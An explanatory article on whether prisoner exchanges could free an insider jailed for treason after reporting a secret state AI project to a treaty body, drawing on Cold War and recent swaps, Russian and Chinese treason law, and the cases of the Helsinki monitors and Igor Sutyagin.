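# Prisoner exchanges as a way out for insiders jailed for treason

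## What is a prisoner exchange, and why might someone who reports an AI treaty violation need one?

A prisoner exchange, or swap, is a deal in which states free prisoners in return for prisoners the other side holds. The United States and the Soviet Union traded captured spies this way during the Cold War, and Russia and Western governments have continued to do so since. Many of the prisoners freed go home to the country that asked for them. Others are citizens of the state that jailed them, some for treason, and are sent abroad.

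Trades of a state's own citizens are relevant to a problem that any binding international limits on AI would create. Suppose an engineer in an authoritarian state discovers that a government laboratory is running an AI project that the state promised not to run and has hidden from the other parties to the agreement. The engineer sends evidence to a foreign body that monitors the agreement, but the security service traces the message and arrests the engineer before they can leave the country. The engineer is an insider, a person with inside knowledge of a state's secret or sensitive work, and also a treaty reporter, an insider who tells a foreign government or an international body that their own state is breaking an agreement.

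The engineer is imaginary, but scientists in sensitive fields do go to prison. Re: Russia, a site that publishes analysis of Russian politics, describes a "hunt for traitors" among Russian scientists who work on hypersonics, the study of flight at more than five times the speed of sound. These scientists are charged with treason, and someone in Russia who reported an AI treaty violation would probably face the same charge.

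### Why asylum does not reach a prisoner

Had the engineer crossed the border first, the obvious protection would be asylum. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone who is outside the country of their nationality and who, because of a well-founded fear of persecution, cannot or will not rely on that country's protection. The requirement to be outside has no exceptions for people with a nationality. A person in a cell in their own country does not meet it, however good the rest of the case. (Even abroad the claim is not automatic. Fear of an ordinary prosecution does not make someone a refugee, so the applicant would have to show, for example, that the charge is a pretext for punishing political opinion, or that the likely sentence is excessive.)

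A person who did not get out has few options left. A court could acquit them, as occasionally happens. In December 1999 a St Petersburg court cleared Aleksandr Nikitin, a former naval officer who had helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona document radioactive contamination from Russia's Northern Fleet. But the defence lawyer Ivan Pavlov told EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, that the last known acquittal in a Russian treason case was also in 1999. The head of state could grant a pardon, which cancels a sentence, usually without declaring the person innocent. Otherwise the prisoner serves the term, unless another government asks for them and offers somebody in return. The government that has the prisoner is then called the holding state, and the government making the offer is the sponsoring state.

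### How an exchange works

No treaty sets out a procedure for prisoner exchanges. Butler (2024), in *7-nation prisoner swap shows how diplomacy, not law, governs exchanges*, describes them as political rather than legal exercises, in which governments bargain case by case according to their own interests and heads of state decide. Valeria Vetoshkina, a lawyer with the human rights organisation OVD-Info, says in Meduza's *Russia traded seven of its citizens for hackers, spies, and an assassin* (2024) that Russian law has no procedure for them either. The sequence below is therefore based on practice, mostly on two large exchanges between Russia and the West, in July 2010 and in Ankara in August 2024.

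The governments first need a channel for negotiating, which can run through diplomats, through a special envoy or directly between intelligence services. The choice can hurt the prisoner. After Russia arrested Evan Gershkovich, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, in March 2023, US officials tried diplomats first because they did not want to lend weight to the claim that he was a spy, according to The Express Tribune's *US-Russia prisoner swap*. CIA officers still put a proposal to their Russian counterparts at a secret meeting in a Middle Eastern capital in late June 2024, about five weeks before the handover, Hansler, Atwood and colleagues report in *Inside the ‘painstaking’ negotiations that led to the biggest prisoner swap*. A government that sponsored someone who reported a treaty violation would have even more reason to worry about making the prisoner look like a spy, since that person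 really would have passed information to foreigners.

Each side then lists the people it wants and finds out what the other will accept for them. A prisoner can get out this way only if an official knows their name and puts it forward. The sponsoring state may well have no prisoners whom the holding state wants. In the 2024 talks, Russia kept asking for Vadim Krasikov, an assassin imprisoned in Germany, not the United States. ABC News' *An assassin, a Putin foe's death, secret talks* describes how American officials asked European foreign ministers which of their prisoners Moscow might want, and how the White House listed political prisoners in Russia who might interest Germany. President Joe Biden then wrote to Chancellor Olaf Scholz to ask for Germany's agreement.

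Once the states agree on whom to exchange, each needs a lawful way to release its prisoners. In 2010 the United States used plea bargains. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ten Russian Agents Plead Guilty and Are to Be Removed*, ten people arrested on 27 June pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court to conspiring to act as unregistered agents of Russia. They had to disclose their true identities and forfeit certain assets, and the United States expelled them immediately. In Russia, President Dmitry Medvedev pardoned four men (Tress, 2010, *The US and Russia agree to one of the biggest exchange*), and Vladimir Putin also signed pardons in 2024.

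According to Butler, Russia has insisted in recent years that a court convict a prisoner before any exchange, reasoning that an unconvicted person should simply go free. Gershkovich, for example, was sentenced to 16 years in July 2024 and exchanged on 1 August. Someone jailed in Russia for reporting a treaty violation should therefore expect a trial and a sentence before any exchange, even if a deal is already under discussion.

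It is less clear whether a pardon implies an admission of guilt. Vetoshkina told Meduza that Russian law does not require convicts to admit anything to receive one, but members of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council have said that the security services often demand an admission anyway. The authorities may also treat the request for a pardon as an admission. When Putin pardoned the former oil tycoon Mikhail Khodorkovsky in 2013, outside any exchange, the Kremlin's spokesman said that Khodorkovsky had indirectly confessed by asking. Khodorkovsky denied it. The question may not have come up for some of the prisoners exchanged in 2024. The politician Andrey Pivovarov learned about the exchange only just before the flight, according to his wife, so he would have had little chance to sign a petition or to refuse.

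The last step is the handover, for which the two sides pick a place, usually in a third country, and bring everyone there at the same time. Before the 2024 exchange, the CIA's director travelled to Turkey to work out the logistics with the head of Turkish intelligence. According to a Turkish Foreign Ministry statement (2024), the exchange involved seven aircraft and 26 people, including two children who were not prisoners. Ten went on to Russia, 13 to Germany and three to the United States. Biden told the waiting American families of the release only after speaking by phone to the freed Americans in Ankara.

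That flight took Gershkovich home, but for Pivovarov it was closer to forced exile, which means being sent out of one's own country without free consent.

### Extradition, transfer, ransom and prisoners of war

Several other procedures also move prisoners across borders, but none fits the case of a treaty reporter jailed at home. In extradition, one state hands a person over to another state that wants to try or punish them, and the sponsoring state has no wish to prosecute the treaty reporter. Under the Council of Europe's 1983 convention on the transfer of sentenced persons, a foreigner in prison can go home to serve the rest of the sentence if the prisoner and both governments agree, but the treaty reporter is already in their home country. An exchange normally ends the imprisonment altogether, and it can apply to a citizen of the holding state.

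Governments also free prisoners for money, sanctions relief or goodwill, sometimes in combination with an exchange. In 2023 the United States and Iran each released five people, and the United States also let about $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue move to accounts in Qatar. Arresting people to trade them for concessions is called hostage diplomacy, and Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Prisoner Exchanges and Hostage Diplomacy in US Foreign Policy* (2024) treats it as a deliberate strategy of Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Occasionally a government frees a prisoner with no visible concession in return. Russia released Stephen Hubbard, a 74-year-old retired teacher from Michigan, in October 2026, and according to RFE/RL's *US Citizen Accused By Moscow Of Fighting For Ukraine Released*, the release was framed as a Kremlin goodwill gesture.

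Prisoner-of-war exchanges, such as those between Russia and Ukraine, are a different kind of exchange. On 23 October 2026, each country handed over 270 soldiers at a border crossing in Belarus, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Ukraine Exchange 540 POWs* (2026). The Geneva Conventions cover prisoners of war, and states hold them because they fought, not because a court convicted them. Large and frequent exchanges of soldiers are therefore no sign that a person convicted of treason has a good chance of being exchanged.

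### Treason and espionage in Russian and Chinese law

Treason is the crime of a citizen who helps a foreign state or organisation against their own. In Russia it falls under Article 275 of the Criminal Code. A notice on the website of the local government of Neya, a town in the Kostroma region, sets out its four forms under the title *Условия наступления уголовной ответственности за государственную измену* ("Conditions for criminal liability for high treason"):

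- spying;
- giving a foreign state, or an international or foreign organisation, a state secret that the person learned through work, study or in certain other ways;
- going over to an enemy, whether by fighting for it or by working for its institutions against Russia's security;
- giving a foreign state, or an international or foreign organisation, money, equipment, advice or other help in activity directed against Russia's security.

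The sentence is 12 to 20 years or life. Until April 2023 the maximum was 20 years.

The words "international organisation" matter for a treaty reporter because an engineer who sends classified files to a treaty's monitoring body has given a state secret to such an organisation. This form of the offence does not require that a spy agency recruited or paid the engineer. If the files turned out not to be secret, prosecutors could still bring charges under the much looser fourth form. They could also use Article 275.1, which parliament added in 2022 and which punishes "confidential cooperation" with a foreign state or with an international or foreign organisation. Russian Life's *FSB's New Treason Trap* (2025) gives the sentencing range as three to eight years. The first defendant, a former prison service employee named Pavel Pishchulin, got five years for writing to an undercover officer of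 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who was posing as a Ukrainian. At least some of the later cases rest on similar stings, so a would-be reporter cannot be sure that a foreign contact is genuine.

Espionage, in Article 276, covers much the same acts as the spying form of treason but applies only to foreigners and stateless people. The wording that SOVA Center (2012) quotes carries a sentence of ten to twenty years. Gershkovich, an American, faced an espionage charge, whereas a Russian citizen accused of the same conduct would face a treason charge and a possible life sentence.

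The FSB investigates treason, and regional courts usually hear the cases in closed session, as Ateo's *Treason cases* explains. Military courts also try many of these cases and generally do not name the defendants. According to Memorial's *Number of 'high treason' and 'espionage' cases this year exceeds total* (2026), the names of 74% of those convicted of treason, espionage and related offences in the first half of 2026 never became public. This secrecy is unjust, and it also makes exchanges harder, because a foreign government cannot ask for a prisoner it has never heard of. A treaty body that lost contact with its source might, however, guess that the source had been arrested.

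China instead separates espionage from providing secrets overseas. In China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), Article 110 punishes espionage with ten years to life, or three to ten years in minor cases. Article 111 covers anyone who provides state secrets or intelligence to an overseas "organization, institution or individual", which is broad enough to include a treaty body. The 1997 text hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) allows a death sentence for military personnel who pass military secrets abroad.

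### Foreigners, dissidents and insiders

Prisoners freed in an exchange have different claims on the government that asks for them, though news reports tend to group them together. In 2024 Russia and Belarus released 16 people, and OSW's *Major East–West prisoner exchange* (2024) separates the American and German citizens among them from eight Russian opposition activists and independent journalists.

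Foreign prisoners have their own government, whose voters may care about them. The United States can formally classify a prisoner as "wrongly detained", which brings the case to the officials who work on releases. Foreigners may also be in prison because they can be traded. In Radio Svoboda's interview *"Ты в моем подчинении". Эван Гершкович*, Gershkovich names a man who, by this account, personally helps choose which foreigners in Russia to arrest and later exchange.

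Domestic dissidents are citizens of the holding state whose offence was political speech or activity. They are publicly known and have friends abroad. Vladimir Kara-Murza, a Kremlin critic and prize-winning writer who was serving 25 years, had been a pallbearer alongside Biden at Senator John McCain's funeral. He was convicted of treason, so the charge alone does not show which kind of prisoner a person is.

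Someone who reports a treaty violation would resemble an insider accused of passing on secrets. The four men Russia released in 2010 were in prison for alleged contact with Western intelligence agencies, and US officials told VOA that three of them had been convicted of treason. One of the four was Igor Sutyagin, an arms researcher. Such insiders are seldom famous, and they are citizens of the state that holds them, which regards them as traitors. Foreign officials may be reluctant to say publicly why they want them released. The cases of foreigners and dissidents are still a useful comparison, but they probably make the odds look better than they are for an unknown engineer.

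### No AI treaty protects a reporter yet

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force both limits AI projects and protects the people who report violations. Some proposed treaties include clauses on whistleblowers. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, was not intended to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported.

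The closest existing agreement is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. It needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Neither Russia nor China has signed. The convention also excludes national defence, which could easily include a hidden state project.

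No one is known to have been imprisoned for reporting an AI treaty violation, so the evidence has to come from people who told outsiders about other broken promises or secrets. Some of the closest parallels are the Soviet citizens who documented their government's breaches of the Helsinki Accords, the 1975 agreement in which Moscow had promised to respect human rights.

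## Were Soviet citizens who reported treaty violations freed by exchange?

A few were freed by exchange. Three members of the Moscow Helsinki Group, which reported Soviet breaches of the Helsinki Accords, left prison or internal exile through deals between Moscow and Washington: Alexander Ginzburg in 1979, and Anatoly Shcharansky and Yuri Orlov in 1986. Most of the other imprisoned monitors served their terms, were pardoned under Mikhail Gorbachev or died in custody.

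Orlov, a physicist, founded the group in May 1976, nine months after the Soviet Union and 34 other states adopted the Helsinki Final Act, the text of the accords. The Final Act was a political commitment, not a legally binding treaty, but the Soviet leadership was proud of it and printed it in full in *Pravda*. According to Open Society Foundations' *Yuri Orlov and the Legacy of Helsinki Watch*, an essay by a co-founder of the American organisation Helsinki Watch, Orlov and other activists learned from the newspaper that their government had promised to respect human rights. They documented how it broke that promise, for example by using psychiatry against dissenters and refusing to let Jews emigrate, and kept Western diplomats and journalists informed. Activists in Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia set up similar groups. In early 1977 the Communist Party leadership decided to stop them, and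 that February the KGB began making arrests.

### Alexander Ginzburg, 1979

Ginzburg, one of the group's founders, also ran a relief fund for political prisoners. The KGB arrested him on 3 February 1977, and the Carter administration took up his case within weeks. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, told the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to express "bewilderment" at this and to describe human rights as an internal matter. In July 1978 a court sentenced Ginzburg to eight years in the camps for anti-Soviet agitation. Despite the Soviet objection, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance publicly condemned the trials of Ginzburg and Shcharansky.

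By then the United States had two prisoners whom Moscow wanted. NISCOM's *Espionage* (1989), a US Navy publication, describes how Navy and FBI agents watched the drop sites where an American officer was leaving information for Soviet contacts. On 20 May 1978 they arrested three Soviet citizens. One had diplomatic immunity, so the United States could only expel him. The other two, UN employees Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, had no immunity, and a court convicted them of espionage.

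Dobrynin and Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, negotiated the exchange from the autumn of 1978, according to Past Daily's *April 28 1979 Spies Dissidents*. Documents in the Bukovsky Archive's *Political releases (April 1979)* (2024) show that the Politburo agreed to a deal in mid-November and approved the final decrees on 24 April 1979. Three days later Carter commuted the two spies' sentences, and the Soviet Union released five prisoners, named in the White House's *United States-Soviet Union Exchange of Prisoners* (1979). They were Ginzburg; Georgi Vins, a Baptist leader; Valentyn Moroz, a Ukrainian historian; and Mark Dymshits and Eduard Kuznetsov, who had planned to hijack an aeroplane to escape the country. Ginzburg was the only member of the Moscow group released and had served just over two years and two months.

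Moscow gained more from the exchange than the return of its two agents. In a later KGB overview, officials described the expulsions as a blow to plans to "unsettle socialism from within". The Soviet Union had also pardoned five other prisoners and sent them to Israel the same month as the exchange, and the officials expected their departure to improve conditions before the 1980 Olympics.

None of the five men traded for the spies had agreed to go. TIME's *From Gulag to Gotham* reports that guards woke them at 4 a.m., gave them suits, told them they were losing their citizenship and rushed them to the airport. Fifty-eight Baptists from Rostov-on-Don demanded that the government restore the citizenship of Vins, one of the five, and let him come back.

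The families had a harder time leaving. The agreement promised that the men's immediate relatives could go "without obstacle or delay", but nobody had defined "immediate". Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that Soviet officials made every step as difficult and unpleasant as they could, but that American protests solved most of the problems. They did not solve the case of Sergei Shibayev, a young man who had lived with the Ginzburgs since he was 14. Before the exchange, Ginzburg had included him in a list of family members that the authorities requested, but they still refused to let him leave. *Political Releases, April 1979* (1979), from the Soviet dissidents' underground journal Chronicle of Current Events, reprints letters in which Shibayev, by then a conscript, reported that an officer had called him a traitor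 and threatened him with prison. Ginzburg's wife waited until February 1980 and then left without him. A sponsoring state would do better to write the relatives' names into the agreement.

### Anatoly Shcharansky, 1986

Shcharansky, who later took the name Natan Sharansky, was a computer specialist whom the authorities had refused permission to emigrate to Israel. The KGB arrested him in mid-March 1977. He faced charges of anti-Soviet agitation and of treason, for allegedly spying for the CIA. Ginzburg and Orlov faced only the agitation charge.

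On 22 June 1978, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, suggested to the Politburo that Shcharansky's trial start on 10 July and said he would get perhaps 15 years, not the death penalty, according to minutes reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive's *Shcharansky's upcoming trial (22 June 1978)* (2018). The court sentenced him to 13 years.

Proposals to trade Shcharansky came up for years before one succeeded. In July 1978 a newspaper story headlined *Shcharansky may be freed in spy-swap*, now in Papers Past, linked him to Enger and Chernyayev, but he was not among the prisoners released when those two went home the following spring. Carter told reporters he would keep pressing. TIME's *An East-West Swap* reports that American officials asked for Shcharansky again in the talks that led to a large East–West exchange in June 1985, but that exchange also went ahead without him.

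Shcharansky's wife, Avital, had left the Soviet Union soon after their wedding, expecting him to follow, and she campaigned around the world for more than a decade. During his trial, Carter sent Leonid Brezhnev a message warning that the treatment of Shcharansky and other supporters of the Final Act could damage relations. JTA's *Special Interview from Mozambique to Moscow* describes two private go-betweens, Ronald Greenwald, a commodities trader who made more than 25 trips to East Germany, and Congressman Benjamin Gilman. They dealt with Wolfgang Vogel, an East Berlin lawyer who had helped arrange spy swaps since 1962.

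Shcharansky was exchanged on 11 February 1986, after almost nine years in custody, on the Glienicke Bridge between West Berlin and Potsdam in East Germany. The Los Angeles Times' *Shcharansky Freed, Gets Warm Welcome in Israel* (1986) lists the others exchanged. The West handed over five alleged spies: a Pole, a Soviet citizen, an East German, and Karl and Hana Koecher, a married couple from Czechoslovakia. The East released Shcharansky and three prisoners held in East Germany: a West German, an East German and a Czechoslovak.

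### How the handover separated Shcharansky from the spies

The United States had always denied that Shcharansky worked for the CIA. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of State George Shultz told the Soviet foreign minister later in 1986, while arguing about another prisoner, that an espionage charge means that a foreign government employs the accused, pays them or gives them instructions. If the United States had accepted Shcharansky as one spy among several, it would have seemed to admit that he had such a relationship with it. This would probably have hurt others too, because articles in *Pravda* had suggested that Orlov also worked for American intelligence, and every Helsinki monitor who had met a Western diplomat was open to the same accusation.

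The Americans therefore demanded that Shcharansky go first. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that after much haggling through Vogel, the two sides agreed to release him alone, 30 minutes before the main swap. He walked over the white line across the middle of the bridge and shook hands with Richard Burt, the US ambassador to West Germany. The two men then drove to an airfield with a police escort. The others crossed only after they had left, and Vogel's wife drove them back and forth in the family's gold Mercedes.

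The East still received five alleged spies in the deal, but the half hour between Shcharansky's release and the rest of the exchange let each government describe the deal in its own way. Washington could secure his release without accepting his treason conviction, and without Moscow having to withdraw it. At least some reporters accepted the American description. *One step across the white line and smiling Shcharansky is free* (Haeger, 1986) called him the only "spy" who was not in the exchange.

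### Yuri Orlov, 1986

The KGB arrested Orlov in February 1977. At his trial in May 1978, the judge kept interrupting him and he could not call defence witnesses. According to a CIA report described in the National Security Archive's *Remembering Professor Yuri Orlov* (2020), the prosecution accused him of sending slanderous fabrications about the Soviet Union abroad but did not mention that he led the Helsinki group. The court sentenced him to seven years in the camps and five of internal exile. Andropov told the Politburo that the court had meant to give him three years but gave him more because he behaved rudely. Orlov served the whole camp term, and from 1984 he lived in a remote Siberian village. By 1986 he was 62 and in very poor health after severe beatings and long spells in solitary confinement.

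A dispute over two other people led to his release. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet employee of the United Nations, for spying. A week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, the Moscow correspondent of *U.S. News & World Report*, just after he accepted a package from an acquaintance. Moscow wanted to trade Daniloff for Zakharov. President Ronald Reagan refused because he regarded Zakharov as a spy and Daniloff as a "hostage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz, Shevardnadze Try Again to Solve Daniloff Case, Other Barriers to Summit*.

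Adding a dissident made the trade easier to defend. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records the American terms that Shultz gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Soviet Union would release Daniloff without trial, and the United States would do the same for Zakharov 24 hours later. Orlov and four or five other people would go free at the same time as Zakharov, preferably in Berlin. Shultz mentioned Ida Nudel and David Goldfarb, who were both ill, among others.

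Shevardnadze accepted the 24-hour gap but refused the extra names. He would offer only Orlov, whom he called a "gift", and only after a delay, so that the release would not look like part of the trade. He then confided that he had been told to insist on a month but would promise ten to fifteen days on his own initiative. Washington had given Moscow a list of 25 dissidents, and Gorbachev had already told the Politburo on 22 September that they should not agree to "more than Daniloff and Orlov in one month".

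Helsinki Watch helped choose Orlov. Its co-founder recalls in the Open Society Foundations essay that a State Department official phoned to say the deal could include one dissident and asked whom the organisation would choose. The question was uncomfortable because everyone else would stay behind. Helsinki Watch chose Orlov because he had started the movement and they had heard he had tuberculosis. Shultz was asking for more than one dissident in the talks, so the official may have been describing what Washington expected to get.

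Daniloff left the Soviet Union at the end of September. On the 30th, Zakharov pleaded no contest in New York and left the country, and Shultz announced that Orlov and his wife would leave the Soviet Union by 7 October. According to the Reagan Library's *Gennadiy Zakharov and Yuriy Orlov* (1986), Reagan told reporters that morning that there was "no connection" between the releases of Daniloff and Zakharov. When a reporter doubted this, Reagan replied that the United States had several times exchanged convicted spies for dissidents. By the time Orlov reached New York, he had spent nine years and eight months in prisons, camps and exile.

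Historians at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, argue that Moscow released Orlov to make the October summit in Reykjavik possible, not as part of the exchange for Daniloff. The Politburo notes support them on the summit, because Reagan had made his attendance depend on Daniloff's release and some progress on the list of 25. But Shultz told Shevardnadze that the separate steps were "all one package", and his proposal tied Orlov's release to Zakharov's. The Soviet Union seems to have received Zakharov, the summit and two extra weeks for 25 members of its UN mission whom the United States was expelling, and to have released Orlov as part of what it gave in return.

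In 1990 a Soviet court annulled Orlov's conviction. According to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), the court found that he had criticised officials for "noncompliance with specific points of international agreements" and that this was no crime. Orlov waited twelve years for this ruling, which came as the political system that had jailed him was collapsing, so it offers only limited hope to others who report treaty violations.

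### The monitors who stayed in prison

The Moscow group disbanded after the authorities had imprisoned or exiled most of its 22 members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Physics Job, Jailed for Dissident Role*. That is at least 12 people, so the three who left through deals were at most a quarter of those punished. The Ukrainian group did worse, as its members were in jail and its work had stopped by 1981, and none of its founders seems to have left through an exchange.

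Several monitors died before they could be freed. Three members of the Ukrainian group, Oleksa Tykhy, Yuriy Lytvyn and the poet Vasyl Stus, died as prisoners in 1984 and 1985. Anatoly Marchenko, a former oil driller and a founding member of the Moscow group, died in Chistopol prison on 8 December 1986, two months after Orlov arrived in the United States. His death, at 48, followed a long hunger strike.

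A change of policy freed far more prisoners than exchanges did. In February 1987 the Soviet government announced that it had pardoned about 140 political prisoners, and other releases followed that year. It is hard to say how many of those freed were Helsinki monitors, but they included Viktor Nekipelov and Tatiana Osipova of the Moscow group and Mykola Rudenko, who had founded the Ukrainian one. Mykola Matusevych, another Ukrainian founder, was not released until 1988. Even so, Orlov, by then campaigning in the West for those left behind, remembered the releases coming "like drops of blood squeezed from a stone".

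The hijacking case shows how much a prisoner's release could depend on having supporters abroad. The would-be hijackers were mostly Jews who wanted to reach Israel, and their trial set off protests around the world. By the end of April 1979 only three were still in custody. The Soviet Union released one, Josif Mendelevich, in 1981. The other two, Alexei Murzhenko and Yury Fyodorov, were the only non-Jews in the group and stayed in the camps. Kuznetsov drew attention to them at a press conference soon after he landed in New York, apparently without effect.

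### How closely do the monitors resemble a treaty reporter?

Like the imaginary engineer, they told foreigners that their own state was breaking an international agreement, and the state imprisoned them for it. The United States was a party to the same agreement, so it could also claim a legitimate interest in the trials, though Moscow never accepted this.

But the monitors signed their reports and announced their group at a press conference, so people abroad already knew their names when the KGB arrested them. An engineer who sends one message in secret would have no such public record.

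The monitors also had campaigns behind them, and an AI researcher might be able to attract some of the same kind of support. The physicist Hans Bethe and other members of Cornell University's physics department led Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Sharansky. It is hard to tell how much such work achieved. Orlov's supporters campaigned for years, and he still served his full camp sentence. He got out when the arrest of an American journalist and a coming summit gave both governments a reason to settle. The campaign probably mattered most then, because it had made Orlov an obvious choice when the State Department needed a name.

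Most of the monitors had no secrets to tell, which is the biggest difference between them and jailed insiders. Anatoly Filatov's case may be a better guide to what happens to an insider accused of passing on real secrets. In April 1978 Soviet officials wrote a memorandum, reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive's *Helsinki Groups & "spies"* (2016), about delaying the trials of Ginzburg, Orlov, Shcharansky and another dissident, along with those of three accused spies, including Filatov. He confessed, and in July a court sentenced him to death, though the authorities apparently spared his life. Carter condemned the dissidents' trials but pointedly did not mention Filatov's, according to the newspaper story in Papers Past. Soviet officials told reporters that they meant Filatov's conviction as a signal about Enger and Chernyayev, but the exchange that sent those two home did not include him.

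A government seeking the release of an engineer who had reported treaty violations could try the argument it used for Shcharansky. If nobody had paid or instructed the engineer, the engineer was not a spy by Shultz's definition. But the argument would be weaker because the engineer's defenders, unlike Shcharansky's, could not deny the whole accusation.

Even if a sponsor wins that argument, the holding state may refuse to let someone with secrets leave. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was the country's most famous dissident and had been in internal exile in Gorky since 1980. When Orlov visited the White House in October 1986, Reagan told him that the United States had asked Moscow to let Sakharov move to Boston, and that the Soviets had called it impossible because Sakharov knew too much about nuclear weapons. Orlov advised Reagan to ask instead that Sakharov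 be allowed to live freely inside the Soviet Union. That December, Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return to Moscow.

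## How was Igor Sutyagin freed in 2010, and what did he have to sign?

Igor Sutyagin, a Russian arms control researcher, left prison in July 2010 because the United States asked for him in exchange for Russian agents whom the FBI had just arrested. Before his release, he had to sign a clemency petition admitting treason, which he had denied for more than ten years. The three men released with him were former intelligence officers.

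### The charge and the trials

Sutyagin headed a military policy department at the Institute of the USA and Canada, a Moscow think tank of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He also wrote paid reports on the Russian armed forces for Alternative Futures, a British consultancy. On 27 October 1999 FSB officers searched his flat in Obninsk and took him to their office, where an investigator questioned him for three days as a witness, without a lawyer. The FSB then opened a treason case. Sutyagin told the Associated Press (2010) that the officers had asked for a conversation and that he was then held for ten years and eight months.

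The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sutyagin v. Russia* (2011) details the prosecution's case. Investigators first accused Sutyagin of passing on secrets about 38 topics and later cut the list to five, including Russia's missile early-warning system and the MiG-29 fighter. They said the people he met in hotels in London, Birmingham, Budapest and Brussels were from American military intelligence. Sutyagin replied that everything he wrote came from published sources. The director of his institute testified that the institute held no state secrets and that Sutyagin had no access to any.

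The Russian government told the Court that Sutyagin had admitted on video that he knew his contacts were foreign agents and continued because he needed the money. In *The Moscow Times' Sutyagin Recounts Prison Life and Spy Swap (2010)*, he said he did not know whether Alternative Futures was a front. He may have unknowingly sold open-source analysis to an intelligence service, although US officials have always denied that he worked for them.

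The first court to hear Sutyagin's case, in Kaluga, decided in December 2001 that the charges were too vague for him to defend himself. It sent the case back for more investigation rather than acquitting him, and kept him in custody. A jury trial began in Moscow in November 2003, but the court's president soon gave the case to another judge without telling the defence why. The new judge chose a new jury and excluded two expert reports that had found no secrets in Sutyagin's material on two of the five topics. She also refused to ask the jurors whether the information was secret or came from closed sources. They convicted him unanimously in April 2004, and he was sentenced to 15 years.

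Amnesty International's *Russia Federation* (2004) called the prosecution politically motivated and said the closed trial had consistently violated fair-trial standards. Sutyagin spent the last five years of his imprisonment near Arkhangelsk, in the far north, where he unloaded logs and taught English. He asked for a pardon in 2007. Guards then caught him with a banned mobile phone. He is sure they staged the incident to give the authorities a reason to refuse the pardon.

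### How the United States chose four names

The FBI had been watching a network of Russian agents in the United States for about a decade when it briefed White House officials in February 2010. Some of the agents seemed to be preparing to leave, so officials began to plan arrests. They were already considering a swap when President Barack Obama first heard about the case on 11 June, according to a New York Times account in the Deccan Herald. They later insisted that they had not ordered the arrests to set up a trade.

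The CIA and the State Department drew up the list of prisoners to ask for. Gulf News' *Russian spy swap plan comes to light* reports that their criteria included humanitarian concerns and espionage. They ruled out anyone with no intelligence connection and found surprisingly few people in Russian prisons whom Moscow had accused of spying for the West.

Sutyagin met both criteria because of an accusation that the United States considered false. American officials described his inclusion as a humanitarian gesture, and he thought they chose him because of the publicity around his case. Amnesty and several scientific organisations had campaigned for him for years. But a researcher imprisoned on another charge, however unjust, would apparently not have been eligible.

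The FBI arrested ten people on 27 June, and prosecutors charged an eleventh who was not in custody, according to the Department of Justice's *Ten Alleged Secret Agents Arrested in the United States* (2010). Lawrence Journal-World's *In swap, spies pawns in a practiced game* reports that about a day later, the CIA told the Russian foreign intelligence service it had a proposal. CIA director Leon Panetta spoke by phone three times with Mikhail Fradkov, the head of the Russian service, and named the four prisoners the United States wanted. They had agreed the details by 4 July, according to BBC News' *US considered spy swap before arrest of Russian agents*.

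The swap took only a week to arrange, partly because the Americans had little reason to keep the ten Russian agents. One official said the United States had nothing to learn from agents it had watched for years. Washington and Moscow also wanted to protect their improving relations, and each promised not to retaliate further.

### The meeting in Lefortovo prison

In early July guards moved Sutyagin from Arkhangelsk to Lefortovo prison in Moscow without telling him why. He began to guess the reason when he saw a bag belonging to Sergei Skripal, a former military intelligence officer convicted of spying for Britain, and when someone photographed him in a shirt and tie.

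Staff then took him to the warden's office, where two Russian generals and three Americans from the embassy were waiting. They gave only their first names. They told him that their countries had agreed to exchange spies and that he was on the list. He would fly to Britain and could return to Russia whenever he liked, but he had to confess.

Sutyagin suggested that he might refuse to sign, to see how they would react. The Americans did not say directly what would happen. The generals became agitated and told him that the deal exchanged one list of people for another, so nobody would go free if he refused. He had no lawyer and less than two hours to decide. The confession was already typed, and he signed it.

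Sutyagin told Katherine Butler (2010), in *Spy-swap scientist pays a price for his freedom*, that he accepted the deal because he felt his family had been in prison with him and he did not want to keep anyone else in jail, including the Russian agents in America. He called the bargain "honour for freedom". He told the Associated Press that he thought it covered 22 people, 11 on each side, but it covered 14.

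The generals' warning may have been a bluff. Moscow wanted its agents back badly enough to offer one of them money and other benefits to consider the deal, so it might have accepted a list of three prisoners. But Sutyagin could not check this from the warden's office, and the Americans, who might have known, did not help him.

In The Moscow Times' *Scientist in Spy Swap Fears New Arrest* (2010), Sutyagin later gave another reason for the demand. He said the ten agents were going to plead guilty in an American court, and the Russian authorities wanted the same from their side. His lawyer said officials had told him that President Medvedev could not pardon Sutyagin unless he admitted guilt. If Vetoshkina of OVD-Info is right that Russian law has no such rule, the wish to match the American pleas explains the demand better.

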